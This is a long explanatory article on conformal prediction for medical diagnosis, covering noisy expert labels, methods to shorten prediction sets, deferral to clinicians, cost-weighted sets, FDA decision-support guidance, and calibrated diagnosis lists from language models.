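All these coverage figures are based on the assumption that the recorded label is correct. In the cervical smear study, the experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hagos and colleagues scored coverage against the majority label, so their figures don't show how often an expert chose a different one.

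The researchers also compared the sets with all the labels that the four experts had given. With one model, a 95% target and the APS method, the sets contained the majority label for 96% of tiles, slightly better than promised, and had an average of 2.08 labels out of four. But on average, 28% of the labels in a set were ones that no expert had chosen, and the sets left out 24% of the labels that experts had chosen. Shorter sets had fewer labels that no expert had chosen, but left out more that experts had. With the same model, the plain cut-off and an 80% target, these figures were 14% and 50%.

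Hagos and colleagues prepared their data in ways that made the diagnoses look more certain than they were. They kept only tiles on which at least two experts agreed, which removed 1,206 of 7,119. They also merged "atypical cells of unknown significance", a category pathologists use when they are unsure, with definite low-grade lesions. Both choices are reasonable for training a model, but a laboratory can't set aside its ambiguous smears, and the study doesn't show what coverage would be on them.

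Wrong labels make the guarantee less certain. Suppose the sets contain the recorded diagnosis for 90% of patients, and the record is wrong for 10%. If the 10% whose recorded diagnosis is missed all have correct records, the sets are certain to contain the true diagnosis for only 80% of patients. If they are instead the patients with wrong records, and their sets happen to contain the true diagnosis, the sets contain the true diagnosis for all patients. A hospital can't tell from its calibration data where in this range it falls.

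Collecting several experts' labels for each case at least shows where they disagree, and a hospital could then report coverage against each expert's label as well as the majority label. Diagnoses confirmed by biopsy would be more reliable labels for calibration, but doctors order biopsies for the patients who worry them, so a cut-off based on those cases may not give the promised coverage for other patients.

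## How can a system avoid long, unhelpful sets?

For a fixed model, the simplest way to shorten prediction sets is to let more of them miss the correct label. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied RAPS, the method that penalises low-ranked labels, to ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. Their sets averaged 37.8 labels at a 99% target, 5.6 at 95% and 2.5 at 90%. Moving from 99% to 95% removed 85% of the labels but made misses five times as common.

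Researchers have tried to shorten sets while missing fewer correct diagnoses than simply cutting candidates would. Some methods improve the model's probabilities or hand difficult cases to a human. Others adjust the length of a set according to how much harm an omission would do. Most tests of these methods compared sets that carry a statistical guarantee with recorded labels. Only one of the studies described below tested its design with clinicians, and it used separate predictions for three conditions instead of prediction sets.

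### Better probabilities

A trivial change to an image can change its prediction set. When Shanmugam and colleagues flipped every ImageNet photograph left to right, 75% of the prediction sets changed length at a 99% target. Their method runs the model on each image and several altered copies, such as shifted or contrast-adjusted versions, then takes a weighted average of the results. They chose the weights using a fifth of the labelled cases and computed the cut-off from the rest. The guarantee still holds because calibration images and new images go through the same fixed process.

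| Photographs | Target coverage | Average labels, original image only | Average labels, with altered copies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 99% | 37.8 | 31.2 | 17% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 95% | 5.6 | 4.9 | 13% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 90% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Wildlife, 10,000 species | 99% | 61.4 | 53.2 | 13% |
| Wildlife, 10,000 species | 95% | 8.0 | 6.7 | 16% |
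| Wildlife, 10,000 species | 90% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 10% |

According to MIT EECS, the method shortens prediction sets by up to 30%, but the average reduction was 10% to 14%. At a 90% coverage target, it removed about a quarter of a label per photograph.

The averaging corrected the model's top answer in only 3% of the sets that became shorter. More often, it moved the true label up from a very low rank, such as from 200th place to 100th, which allowed a stricter cut-off. A model with only four possible diagnoses would probably gain less, because the true one can't rank that low. Each altered copy also requires another run of the model, and the alterations have to make medical sense. Flipping a chest X-ray, for example, puts the heart on the wrong side, though the same change is harmless in a photograph used to identify a bird.

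Using a more accurate model can shorten sets more than using altered copies of the input image. On ImageNet, at a 99% coverage target, a larger network produced sets averaging 29.6 labels, compared with 37.8 for a smaller network that was about two percentage points less accurate.

Hirsch and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set with Applications to Medical Imaging*, tried giving each image its own cut-off. They trained a second network to predict how far down the model's ranking the true label would be, measured by total probability, then used calibration cases to correct its errors. At a 90% target, this reduced the average set on images of eight kinds of kidney cell from 2.32 labels, with the best existing method, to 2.21. On CT images of 11 organs, it made almost no difference (2.26 against 2.25). RAPS and APS performed similarly on these tasks, as expected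 with so few labels.

Finding the gene behind an inherited eye disease is one medical task that does have many labels. In *Next-generation phenotyping of inherited retinal diseases from multimodal imaging with Eye2Gene*, Pontikos, Woof and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose among 63 genes from retinal scans. They compared three conformal methods and kept the one with the shortest sets at a given coverage. Its sets averaged 8.1 genes and contained the right one for 90.5% of patients. A list fixed at five genes contained it for 83.9%, so raising coverage by about seven percentage points required roughly three more genes per patient on average.

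Whether eight candidates are too many depends on what the clinician does with them. A genetic test can examine many genes at once, and Pontikos and colleagues expect their model mainly to guide such tests and help interpret the results. Eight diagnoses that each needed a separate biopsy would be much more burdensome. The task is also very hard for specialists. When eight ophthalmologists each named five genes from a single image, they included the right one 29.5% of the time on average, compared with 76% for the model.

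The list of 63 genes accounts for about 90.5% of genetically diagnosed cases in Europe and misses the rest, so coverage among all such patients could be as low as 0.905 × 0.90, or about 81%.

### Deferring before calibration

A system can also defer the cases that would get the longest sets, but doing so after calibration can lower coverage among the sets that people see. Suppose sets have 90% coverage overall, and the longest fifth always contain the true label. If the system hides that fifth, coverage among the remaining sets is only (90 − 20) ÷ 80 = 87.5%.

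Babbar and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding which cases to defer before they calibrate:

1. Train a model that can answer "defer" as well as any of the labels. The training rewards it for deferring cases that a human expert would get right.
2. Run the model on the calibration set and remove every case it would defer.
3. Compute the cut-off from the remaining cases.
4. For a new case, either defer to the human or build a prediction set with that cut-off.

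The guarantee now applies to the cases where someone sees a set. The cut-off also becomes stricter if the deferred cases are the difficult ones. In the earlier example with 99 calibration cases, the cut-off was the 90th smallest score. If the model deferred the 20 cases with the highest scores, 79 would remain, and the cut-off would be the 72nd smallest. A real model couldn't pick out those 20 exactly, because the scores depend on the true labels.

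In a test on photographs in 100 categories, deferring 20% of cases reduced the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36 at a 90% coverage target. Part of this reduction occurs because the difficult cases no longer count towards the average. Clinicians also have to handle a fifth of the cases without help, and the hospital needs a calibration set about 25% larger to keep coverage equally stable.

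Babbar and colleagues then tested the scheme on 60 lay people in two groups. Each person labelled 15 photographs. One group saw ordinary conformal sets. The other saw the shorter sets for 12 photographs and no advice for the remaining three.

| | Ordinary sets | Shorter sets with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 15 photographs | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy, 12 photographs not deferred | 0.81 | 0.88 |
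| Usefulness, out of 10 | 6.32 | 7.93 |
| Trust in the model, out of 10 | 6.87 | 8.00 |

The overall difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference on the 12 photographs narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Those 12 are the fairer test of set length, because both the longer and shorter sets contained the right label. Participants picked a wrong label from the longer sets 19% of the time, compared with 6% for the shorter sets.

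The scheme could help much more easily on the three deferred photographs, because the researchers had chosen ones whose ordinary sets omitted the right label. People who saw those sets chose a wrong label from them 93% of the time. A real system would also defer some cases in which the set would have helped. More than a third of the overall gain came from these three photographs, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of deferral.

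### A guarantee for the short answers

Ordinary coverage doesn't guarantee that single-answer sets are reliable. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues guarantee the reliability of single answers directly. Their software sorts head CT scans by the model's estimated probability of a serious abnormality, without building a prediction set. It labels scans above an upper cut-off high-risk and scans below a lower one low-risk, and gives no answer for those in between.

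The designer chooses a minimum accuracy for each group, for example that at least 90% of patients in the high-risk group have an abnormality and at least 95% of those in the low-risk group do not. The method then uses local scans with known results to find cut-offs that meet both targets with high probability.

With these targets, the software gave no answer for 14% of scans and raised 8 false alarms. It raised 233 when it used a single cut-off to classify every scan while meeting the 95% target for low-risk patients, and only 55% of the patients it then called abnormal really were.

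The low-risk guarantee failed on a second set of 827 scans, which an experienced neuroradiologist had labelled with particular care. The target was 95%, but only 87% to 94% of the patients classed as low-risk had no abnormalities, depending on the version of the method. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from routine radiology reports and probably missed more abnormalities than the neuroradiologist did. A hospital that calibrated on its own reports could make the same mistake without noticing. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose using the software only to change the order in which radiologists read the scans, which would limit the consequences because a radiologist would still see every scan.

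Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method that combines this approach with prediction sets. StratCP limits the error rate among patients who get a single answer, and gives the others a prediction set with its own coverage guarantee. It can also favour sets of diseases that clinical guidelines relate to one another.

### What clinicians do when advice disappears

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a clinician who gets no advice decides exactly as if the software didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians. The patients came from real hospital records and had acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. Each condition has its own standard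 treatment.

Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, about half of the clinicians saw the AI's prediction for each of the three conditions as a score from 0 to 100. The others saw the same predictions, except where the system withheld one and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones so that the system would not be perfect. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

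| | No AI | Advice shown, nearly all of it wrong | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decision | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatment, when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatment, when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong advice brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but missed treatment stayed as common as when clinicians saw the wrong advice. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Overall accuracy was still lower, at 55% against 62%, but that difference was not significant.

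Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though these clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other two conditions. If either explanation is right, prediction sets could have a similar effect, because a clinician may treat any diagnosis outside the set as ruled out. Deferring the whole case, as Babbar and colleagues did, at least leaves no other candidates on the screen to distract the clinician.

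Clinicians who had used decision-support software before seemed to cope better when the system withheld advice. Their rate of missed treatment was only 2 points higher than with no AI, compared with 13 points higher for the others. Training might help, but the study doesn't show that it would, because the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for significance and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

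Clinicians in the experiment always saw the three patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the later errors. Real software can't identify which of its predictions are wrong, so it would have to withhold the uncertain ones. That would leave some confident errors on the screen and hide more of the correct advice.

### Putting a price on errors and length

A plain probability cut-off does not account for which omissions are dangerous. In the study of Parkinson's disease and disorders that resemble it, Bi and colleagues used a function that penalises both omissions and long sets. The length penalty is 0 for a set with one label, 0.5 for two labels and 1 for all three. Leaving out the recorded diagnosis adds a penalty that depends on the mistake, and this penalty is high for calling a sick person healthy.

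As an invented example, suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.80 for healthy, 0.15 for Parkinson's and 0.05 for the atypical group. The penalty is 4 for calling a sick person healthy, 1 for confusing the two kinds of disease, and 0.5 for adding a second label. Returning only "healthy" has an expected penalty of 0.20 × 4 = 0.80. Returning "healthy" and "Parkinson's" has an expected penalty of 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.55, so the system returns both. With the same probabilities but a penalty of only 2 for calling a sick person healthy, returning "healthy" alone would have an expected penalty of 0.40, so the system would return one label.

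Bi and colleagues calculated these costs in 21 analyses with different assumptions, mainly about missing data. The system started with a short set and added labels if doing so lowered the highest of the 21 expected costs.

| Rule | Average labels, out of 3 | Coverage, Parkinson's | Coverage, atypical | Coverage, healthy | Sets with all 3 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the sets from all 21 analyses | 2.29 | 98.7% | 100% | over 99% | 31.7% |
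| Combine the scores into one shorter set | 1.81 | 89.9% | 96.7% | 88.9% | 9.1% |
| Add labels to the shorter set according to cost | 2.04 | 100% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 22.0% |

Under the cost rule, every set included Parkinson's. This explains the 100% coverage for Parkinson's, but it also means that a clinician could never use the sets to rule it out. Coverage for healthy people was lower than average among the records with the most missing information, where the sets included "healthy" for only 81% of healthy people. The researchers chose the penalties themselves and do not present them as a measure of clinical benefit.

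Li and Yu build sets around the action that each set leads to. For every possible set, their system first finds the action with the least bad worst case, using Wang and Dobriban's correction for diagnoses outside the set. It then chooses the set with the lowest score:

score = worst-case loss − β × probability inside the set + γ × probability of a severe condition,

where the last term counts only if the action would be harmful for a severe case. A larger β favours coverage, and a larger γ favours avoiding harmful actions.

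Suppose a model gives a harmless mole a probability of 0.80 and melanoma 0.20. With losses invented for this example, the first two terms add up to −3.5 for a set with only the mole, which leads to routine follow-up, and −3.0 for a set with both, which leads to a biopsy. Without the last term, the system chooses routine follow-up because it has the lower score. With a γ of 3, the last term adds 3 × 0.20 = 0.6 to the mole-only score, raising it to −2.9, so the system chooses the set with both labels and the biopsy.

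The harm penalty makes harmful actions rarer but sets longer. With it, the average set contained 1.7 of four labels for chest X-rays, 6.2 of eight for skin lesions and 4.4 of five for diabetic eye disease. A dermatologist would learn little from a list of six conditions out of eight. Li and Yu use the sets mainly to choose an action, so a hospital that adopted their method might do better to display only the action.

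The results also depend on the penalties assigned to different actions. When Li and Yu halved the penalty for harmful actions on the chest X-rays, the rate of such actions rose from 0.54% to about 3%. When they let the system refer patients to a human for a very small penalty, it referred every patient.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

A low error rate in a small test is weak evidence of safety. Li and Yu therefore certify a claim only if separate test cases strongly support it. For example, a 5% claim means at most 5% of patients with a severe condition would get a harmful action. Certification also requires sets with at least 95% coverage. For subgroups, such as patients with one kind of cancer, the method either certifies the claim or refuses to certify it.

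At 5%, they could certify the overall claims for chest X-rays and skin lesions, and a separate claim for melanoma. They refused the claim for squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, because the test included only 42 cases. Even with no harmful actions among those cases, the true rate could have been as high as 21.6%.

Li and Yu could not certify any policy at a 1% limit on harmful actions, mostly because doing so requires so many severe cases. If the true rate of harmful actions were 1%, the chance of seeing none among n severe cases would be 0.99ⁿ. With a single test and the usual 5% risk of a false claim, 299 severe cases without a harmful action would be enough. But Li and Yu tested many candidate policies at once, and one of them could easily look safe by luck. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 1,000 cases or more.

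| | Severe cases available | Needed for a 5% claim | Needed for a 2% claim | Needed for a 1% claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 242 | 614 | 1,233 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 199 | 505 | 1,015 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 65 | 180 | 457 | 918 |

These numbers assume no harmful actions, so any error would raise them. Testing fewer policies lowers them, but even with one candidate policy, the chest X-ray claim would need 459 cases. A clinic that diagnosed 100 severe skin cancers a year would need about ten years to collect enough cases for the 1% claim.

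If a policy fails certification, the hospital doesn't have enough evidence to promise patients a rate of harmful actions below 1%, but the policy isn't necessarily dangerous. With the policies chosen for the 1% limit, harmful actions occurred in 0.50% of severe chest X-ray cases and 0.87% of severe skin cases in the final test data.

### Choosing what to display

A system could choose among four displays for each patient's result, though the evidence from clinicians is stronger for some displays than for others.

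| Display | When it might suit | Evidence from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | The system has a low measured error rate when it gives a single answer | In the ECG experiment, cardiologists did worse with one diagnosis than with simulated sets |
| A short set | A few candidates are plausible and the clinician has time to check them | Simulated sets and ordinary candidate lists helped when they contained the true diagnosis |
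| A dangerous diagnosis flagged separately | A serious condition is unlikely but too harmful to miss | None of the clinician experiments described so far tested this |
| No advice | The set would be very long, or the case is unfamiliar | Jabbour and colleagues found less unnecessary treatment than with wrong advice, but more missed treatment than with no AI |

None of those experiments tested a system that switches among all four. Two of the four clinicians Lu and colleagues interviewed wanted to hide low-confidence output, but the withholding study suggests that a blank space can mislead. A message such as "not assessed: consider pneumonia independently" might work better, but that also needs testing.

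A system could keep its main set short and use a separate flag for one dangerous disease. Melanoma, for example, could have its own cut-off, calibrated to flag 95% of cases. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, 20 of them melanomas, and the flag also appears for 15% of the other 980. It would catch 19 melanomas and raise 147 false alarms, so about one flag in nine would be correct. Doctors might accept that if the next step is a closer look, but probably not if every flag leads to a biopsy. They might also take the absence of a flag as an all-clear, even though the flag would miss one melanoma in 20.

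The designer should fix the rule for choosing a display before calibration, for the same reason that Babbar and colleagues remove deferred cases first.

### One recommendation or several under the FDA's guidance

Whether software shows one answer or several can also affect how US regulators treat it. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria from medical device rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document it revised that January.

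One criterion is that the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that, under the 2022 version of the guidance, software failed this criterion if it gave a single specific answer instead of a list of options. This gave developers a regulatory reason to show several candidates, whether or not doing so improved clinicians' decisions.

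The 2026 version relaxes this position. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If other appropriate options exist, a single recommendation still makes the software a medical device, as the consultancy Hardian Health points out. The National Law Review notes that the FDA doesn't explain in the guidance how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The revision also drops an earlier discussion of automation bias.

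A set with only one diagnosis may not qualify for the new exception, because it shows only that one label passed a statistical cut-off. A clinician might still have good reason to consider another diagnosis.

Most of the systems that researchers have built with prediction sets, however, analyse medical images. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, explains that another of the exemption's criteria excludes such software. A program that reads CT scans or retinal images therefore falls outside the exemption whether it shows one diagnosis or five.

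## Can a language model's list of diagnoses carry a guarantee?

A language model asked for "five possible diagnoses" returns a list with no stated coverage. The five might include the true diagnosis for 95% of patients or for 50%, and a reader can't tell which. Researchers have tried three main fixes: restricting the model to a coded list of diseases, sampling answers until the set passes a calibrated test, and deleting statements with too little support. They have checked the results against recorded answers and, in one study, against radiologists' grades. None of the studies described below gave clinicians language model output with a guarantee and measured their decisions.

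The standard conformal procedure scores every label on a fixed list, but a language model has no such list. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are too many possible answers to score them all. Software can only sample answers by asking the same question repeatedly. The answers vary because the model picks tokens partly at random.

Another problem is that synonyms can split one diagnosis into several answers. If a model answers "pericarditis" 30% of the time, "heart attack" 25% and "myocardial infarction" 20%, pericarditis looks like the leading diagnosis, even though the other two names mean the same disease and together make up 45%. The hardest problem is that the model may never write the true diagnosis, in which case no cut-off can include it.

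A hospital could still calibrate a plain ranked list. It would need 99 past cases, a long list from the model for each, and someone to find the position of the true diagnosis. If the 90th smallest position were 7, showing doctors the top seven diagnoses for each future patient would give 90% coverage, under the usual assumption of exchangeability. If the true diagnosis were missing from ten or more of the 99 lists, as can easily happen with hard cases, no cutoff within those lists would guarantee 90%. AMIE's lists of ten contained the right diagnosis for 59.1% of the journal puzzles described earlier, so no shorter version of them could have reached 90%.

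### Restricting the model to a coded list

The simplest way to restore a fixed list is to ask multiple-choice questions. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) describes doing this with medical exams. The model answers with one option, and the researchers also extract its raw scores for the others. The usual calibration then works, with the usual guarantee.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports results for three models with 70 billion parameters. On diagnosis questions, with a target of about 90%, coverage was 85.2%, 89.7% and 95.3%, and the sets averaged 1.1 to 1.4 options. The sets were short in large part because each exam question already came with a handful of options that included the right one.

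Choosing from a coded list of real diseases is a harder test. In *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models*, Coutinho, Correia and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to name the underlying cause of death on Portuguese death certificates. Their data included 843,103 certificates and 3,644 codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). At each step, the software allowed only tokens that could continue the description of a valid code, so the model could not invent a disease or use an unofficial name.

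For each certificate, the researchers sampled ten descriptions and scored each by its average log probability per token, because a sum would penalise long descriptions. They converted the scores into probabilities and gave every other code a probability of zero. With a 90% coverage target, most sets contained a single code. The model's top code was right for 80.6% of certificates.

The guarantee holds even when none of the ten samples is right, but the sets may be too large to use. With the plain score of 1 − p, a code that the model didn't return scores 1. If the model misses the true code in only a few calibration cases, the cut-off stays below 1 and the sets contain only sampled codes. If it misses the true code in more than about 10% of them, the cut-off rises to 1 and every set contains all 3,644 codes. Coutinho and colleagues' sets were short, which shows that their miss rate was well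 below that level.

Their model's accuracy fell on later certificates, to 74.7% for the last six months of 2021. Coverage probably fell too if the cut-off stayed the same. In those months, 71 certificates had codes that were absent from the training data, and the model got one of them right. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports a similar weakness in rare-disease diagnosis, where conformal calibration failed to meet its guaranteed error rate on diseases absent from the calibration data. Collecting enough cases may not be realistic, since certifying 80% accuracy on ultrarare diseases would take about 26,600 patients, even for a system that answers only a tenth of cases.

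A fixed list also doesn't prevent uneven coverage. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, a GPT model read notes from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. Overall coverage exceeded the 90% target, but coverage among patients who survived was well below it, because the model was overconfident in some of its wrong predictions.

In interviews and meetings, clinical coders in the Portuguese project said that the model's suggestions were easy to fit into their work. These coders classify deaths for national statistics and don't treat patients. The researchers didn't measure whether the suggestions made the coders faster or more accurate.

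### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, leave the model free to write anything. Their software builds a set for each case as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise, add it.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or the sampling budget has run out. Otherwise, sample again.

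Each "enough" is a cut-off, and the designer uses calibration cases to choose three cut-offs that work together. The guarantee might be, for example, a 95% chance that calibration produces cut-offs with which at least 90% of new sets contain an acceptable answer. This form of guarantee avoids the averaging over calibration sets that Kladny and colleagues criticised.

Sometimes no cut-offs meet the target. If the model chose from a fixed list of labels, the designer could then show every label. Free text has no complete list, so the designer has to refuse the task or offer a weaker guarantee.

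Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate how much a designer can promise:

lowest possible error rate = calibration cases with no right answer among the samples ÷ (n + 1).

Suppose a hospital samples 20 answers for each of 2,000 calibration questions, and for 300 questions all 20 are wrong. The lowest possible error rate is 300 ÷ 2,001, or 15%, so the hospital can't promise more than 85% coverage.

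Li and colleagues tested this limit on six collections of questions, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, contain medical exam questions, which the researchers converted into open-ended ones. Coverage usually fell short of the target when the chosen error rate was below the limit, and met the target or came close when it was above. Taking more samples lowered the limit, but each extra sample helped less than the one before.

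*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows how far coverage can fall below its target when a designer ignores the limit. Azizi sampled 50 answers to each of 2,104 general questions, none chosen to test medicine, and aimed for 90% coverage, but the average was about 65%. In 16 of the 18 main tests, coverage exactly equalled the share of questions for which the right answer appeared among the samples. The models were small by current standards, and a leading model would presumably produce the right answer more often. But within one family, moving from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised that share only from 61% to 66%.

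One option is to guarantee 90% coverage only for questions where the model produced the right answer at least once. This guarantee is valid, but a doctor with a new patient cannot tell whether it applies.

Another approach is to let the system add an "abstain" label, and count the label as correct when the right answer is missing from the samples. By this measure, Azizi's best detector reached 92.4%, above the target. But it added the label to 45.9% of questions, and the right answer was missing in only 57% of those. A hospital that read only the 92.4% would misjudge the system, so Azizi recommends also reporting ordinary coverage and the abstention rate.

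Both methods also have to group synonyms. Li and colleagues merge answers within a set when software rates them as nearly identical in meaning, which shortens the sets. Azizi groups answers before building the set and represents each group by its most common answer. If the grouping is too cautious, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" remain separate candidates, which wastes the reader's time. Grouping too freely is more dangerous, because a set can count as correct when it shows the name of a different disease instead of the true diagnosis.

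### Who decides that an answer is right?

With a coded list, the software only has to check whether two codes match. With free text, each answer has to be judged acceptable or not, and researchers usually leave this to software because calibration needs thousands of judgements. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if it scored high enough on similarity to the reference answer. "Type 1 diabetes" could easily score high enough to be accepted when the reference is "type 2 diabetes".

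In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists grade 970 computer-written reports, ten for each of 97 chest X-rays. The radiologists compared each report with the image and passed it if its clinically relevant findings were correct. Only 39.4% of the computer-written reports passed. Thirty of the 97 original reports by human radiologists also failed.

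The researchers then compared these grades with scores from CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from two reports and measures how well they match. Earlier conformal studies had used CheXbert to decide which reports were acceptable, but its scores showed no positive relationship with the radiologists' grades. CheXbert counts a missed collapsed lung and an invented minor bone change as one error each, and it penalises a correct finding that the original report left out. GREEN, the best of the 14 measures tested, had a correlation of 0.70 with the grades, probably because it gives more weight to clinically significant errors.

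Kontogeorgis and colleagues also built sets of reports with two versions each of SCOPE-Gen and Quach and colleagues' method. They calibrated the methods on either CheXbert's judgements or the radiologists' grades, and used the grades to measure coverage in both cases.

| Method | Target coverage | Calibrated on | Coverage | Average reports in set, out of 10 | Calibrations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
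| Quach and colleagues | 70% | CheXbert | 75–76% | 9.6–9.9 | single run |
| SCOPE-Gen | 70% | CheXbert | 67–68% | 4.7–5.0 | single run |
| Quach and colleagues | 70% | Radiologists | 64–65% | 8.0–8.9 | 3–6 of 100 |
| SCOPE-Gen | 70% | Radiologists | 62–73% | 5.5–8.6 | 31–100 of 100 |
| Quach and colleagues | 55% | Radiologists | 70–72% | 7.8 | 48–55 of 100 |
| SCOPE-Gen | 55% | Radiologists | 56–60% | 3.1 | 100 of 100 |

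A set of nine or ten complete reports for one X-ray is useless, and even three would take longer to read than one. The targets are also far below what a hospital would want. Most of the difficulty comes from the model, which wrote an acceptable report less than half the time. A better model should give shorter sets. Calibration on the radiologists' grades used only 77 X-rays, which helps explain why it failed so often. The averages for the method that worked 3 to 6 times in 100 are almost no guide to what a new hospital would get.

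This is the closest any of these studies came to a test with clinicians, but the radiologists graded single reports and never used a prediction set to read an X-ray.

### Removing weakly supported statements

Other researchers keep a single answer and delete the parts most likely to be wrong. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the method. Software splits each calibration answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For each answer, it records the highest score that any false claim received. It sets the cut-off from these scores in the usual way. In a new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below the cut-off.

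According to *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), the guarantee is that all the claims left after filtering are true with a probability of at least 1 − α. The true diagnosis may still be missing. If every diagnosis the model proposed is wrong, the filter should delete them all, and the empty answer counts as a success.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85 and a model's answer about a breathless patient contains three claims:

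| Claim | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A clot in the lung can cause sudden breathlessness | 0.97 | Kept |
| A CT scan with contrast can show such a clot | 0.93 | Kept |
| This patient most likely has a clot in the lung | 0.60 | Deleted |

Filtering leaves the doctor with two true textbook statements but removes the only one about the patient. Li and colleagues make this criticism more generally, saying that filtering can leave answers too vague to help. It can also remove a step that later claims depend on, which is why *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

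The medical evidence has the same weakness as the X-ray reports. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) used 2,000 answers to medical questions, containing 33,833 claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and labelled each claim by whether a reference answer supported it. A guarantee calibrated on these labels covers agreement with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose labels may differ from a doctor's.

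I think this method suits patient leaflets or guideline summaries better than differential diagnosis. A differential is useful because it includes possibilities that are probably wrong, and filtering for truth removes them.

### Broad sets from models that read images

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, reviews 106 studies of conformal methods for language models. In the review, methods for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, had almost no under-coverage but more over-coverage than methods for text-only models. Over-coverage means that sets contain the right answer more often than the target requires, for example 97% of the time instead of 90%. Such sets usually give the reader extra candidates to consider.

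The review, published in August 2026, covers language models in general. Omnicuris, a site that offers continuing education to doctors, summarised it as a review of healthcare AI. Omnicuris added its own example of a plausible consequence, an imaging model that returns an overly broad differential diagnosis. It also described conformal prediction as robust to dataset shift, but dataset shift is one of the main ways to lose the guarantee.

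Ashby and colleagues don't claim to know why the image methods are more cautious. The tasks may be responsible, since models that read images are given different tasks from those that read only text. In the chest X-ray results, only one of the two methods fits the pattern. With CheXbert calibration, Quach and colleagues' method exceeded its target with very long sets, while SCOPE-Gen fell slightly short of its target.

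The review also found that methods that only compare a model's answers had, on average, lower coverage error and smaller sets than methods that use its internal probabilities. Ashby and colleagues had expected the opposite. A hospital whose commercial model hides these probabilities may therefore lose little.

### An electrocardiogram report that can't add diagnoses

A designer can also avoid the problem by letting other software choose the diagnoses and using the language model only to write them up. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, built such a system for electrocardiograms. They used PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second recordings from 18,869 patients, and 23 diagnostic labels, one of which is "normal". The system works in five steps:

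1. A neural network gives each of the 23 labels a probability. Several can be true at once.
2. The software finds the ten most similar recordings in the training data and checks how many have each label.
3. It combines the two kinds of evidence into one score per label and keeps the labels that pass a calibrated cut-off.
4. A fixed template turns the set into a plain report, and a small language model rewrites it as fluent prose.
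5. A checking program rejects the text if it names a diagnosis outside the set or contains anything that looks like a measurement. The language model gets one more try, and if that fails too, the clinician sees the plain report.

Because a patient can have several findings, the guarantee limits the average share of a patient's true findings that the set misses. A set that includes three of a patient's four findings misses 25% of them. With a limit of 10%, more than 10% of patients can have a missed finding. If every patient had two findings, for example, the system could miss one of them in 20% of patients and still meet the limit.

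At a 10% target, the average share missed on the test recordings was 10.2%, and the sets averaged 2.86 labels. The sets averaged 4.17 labels at a 5% target and 1.91 at a 20% target. Without the similar recordings, the average at the 10% target rose only slightly, to 2.92 labels. The published figures also imply that only about 42% of the listed labels were in the cardiologists' annotations, so a clinician would have to reject more than half of those listed.

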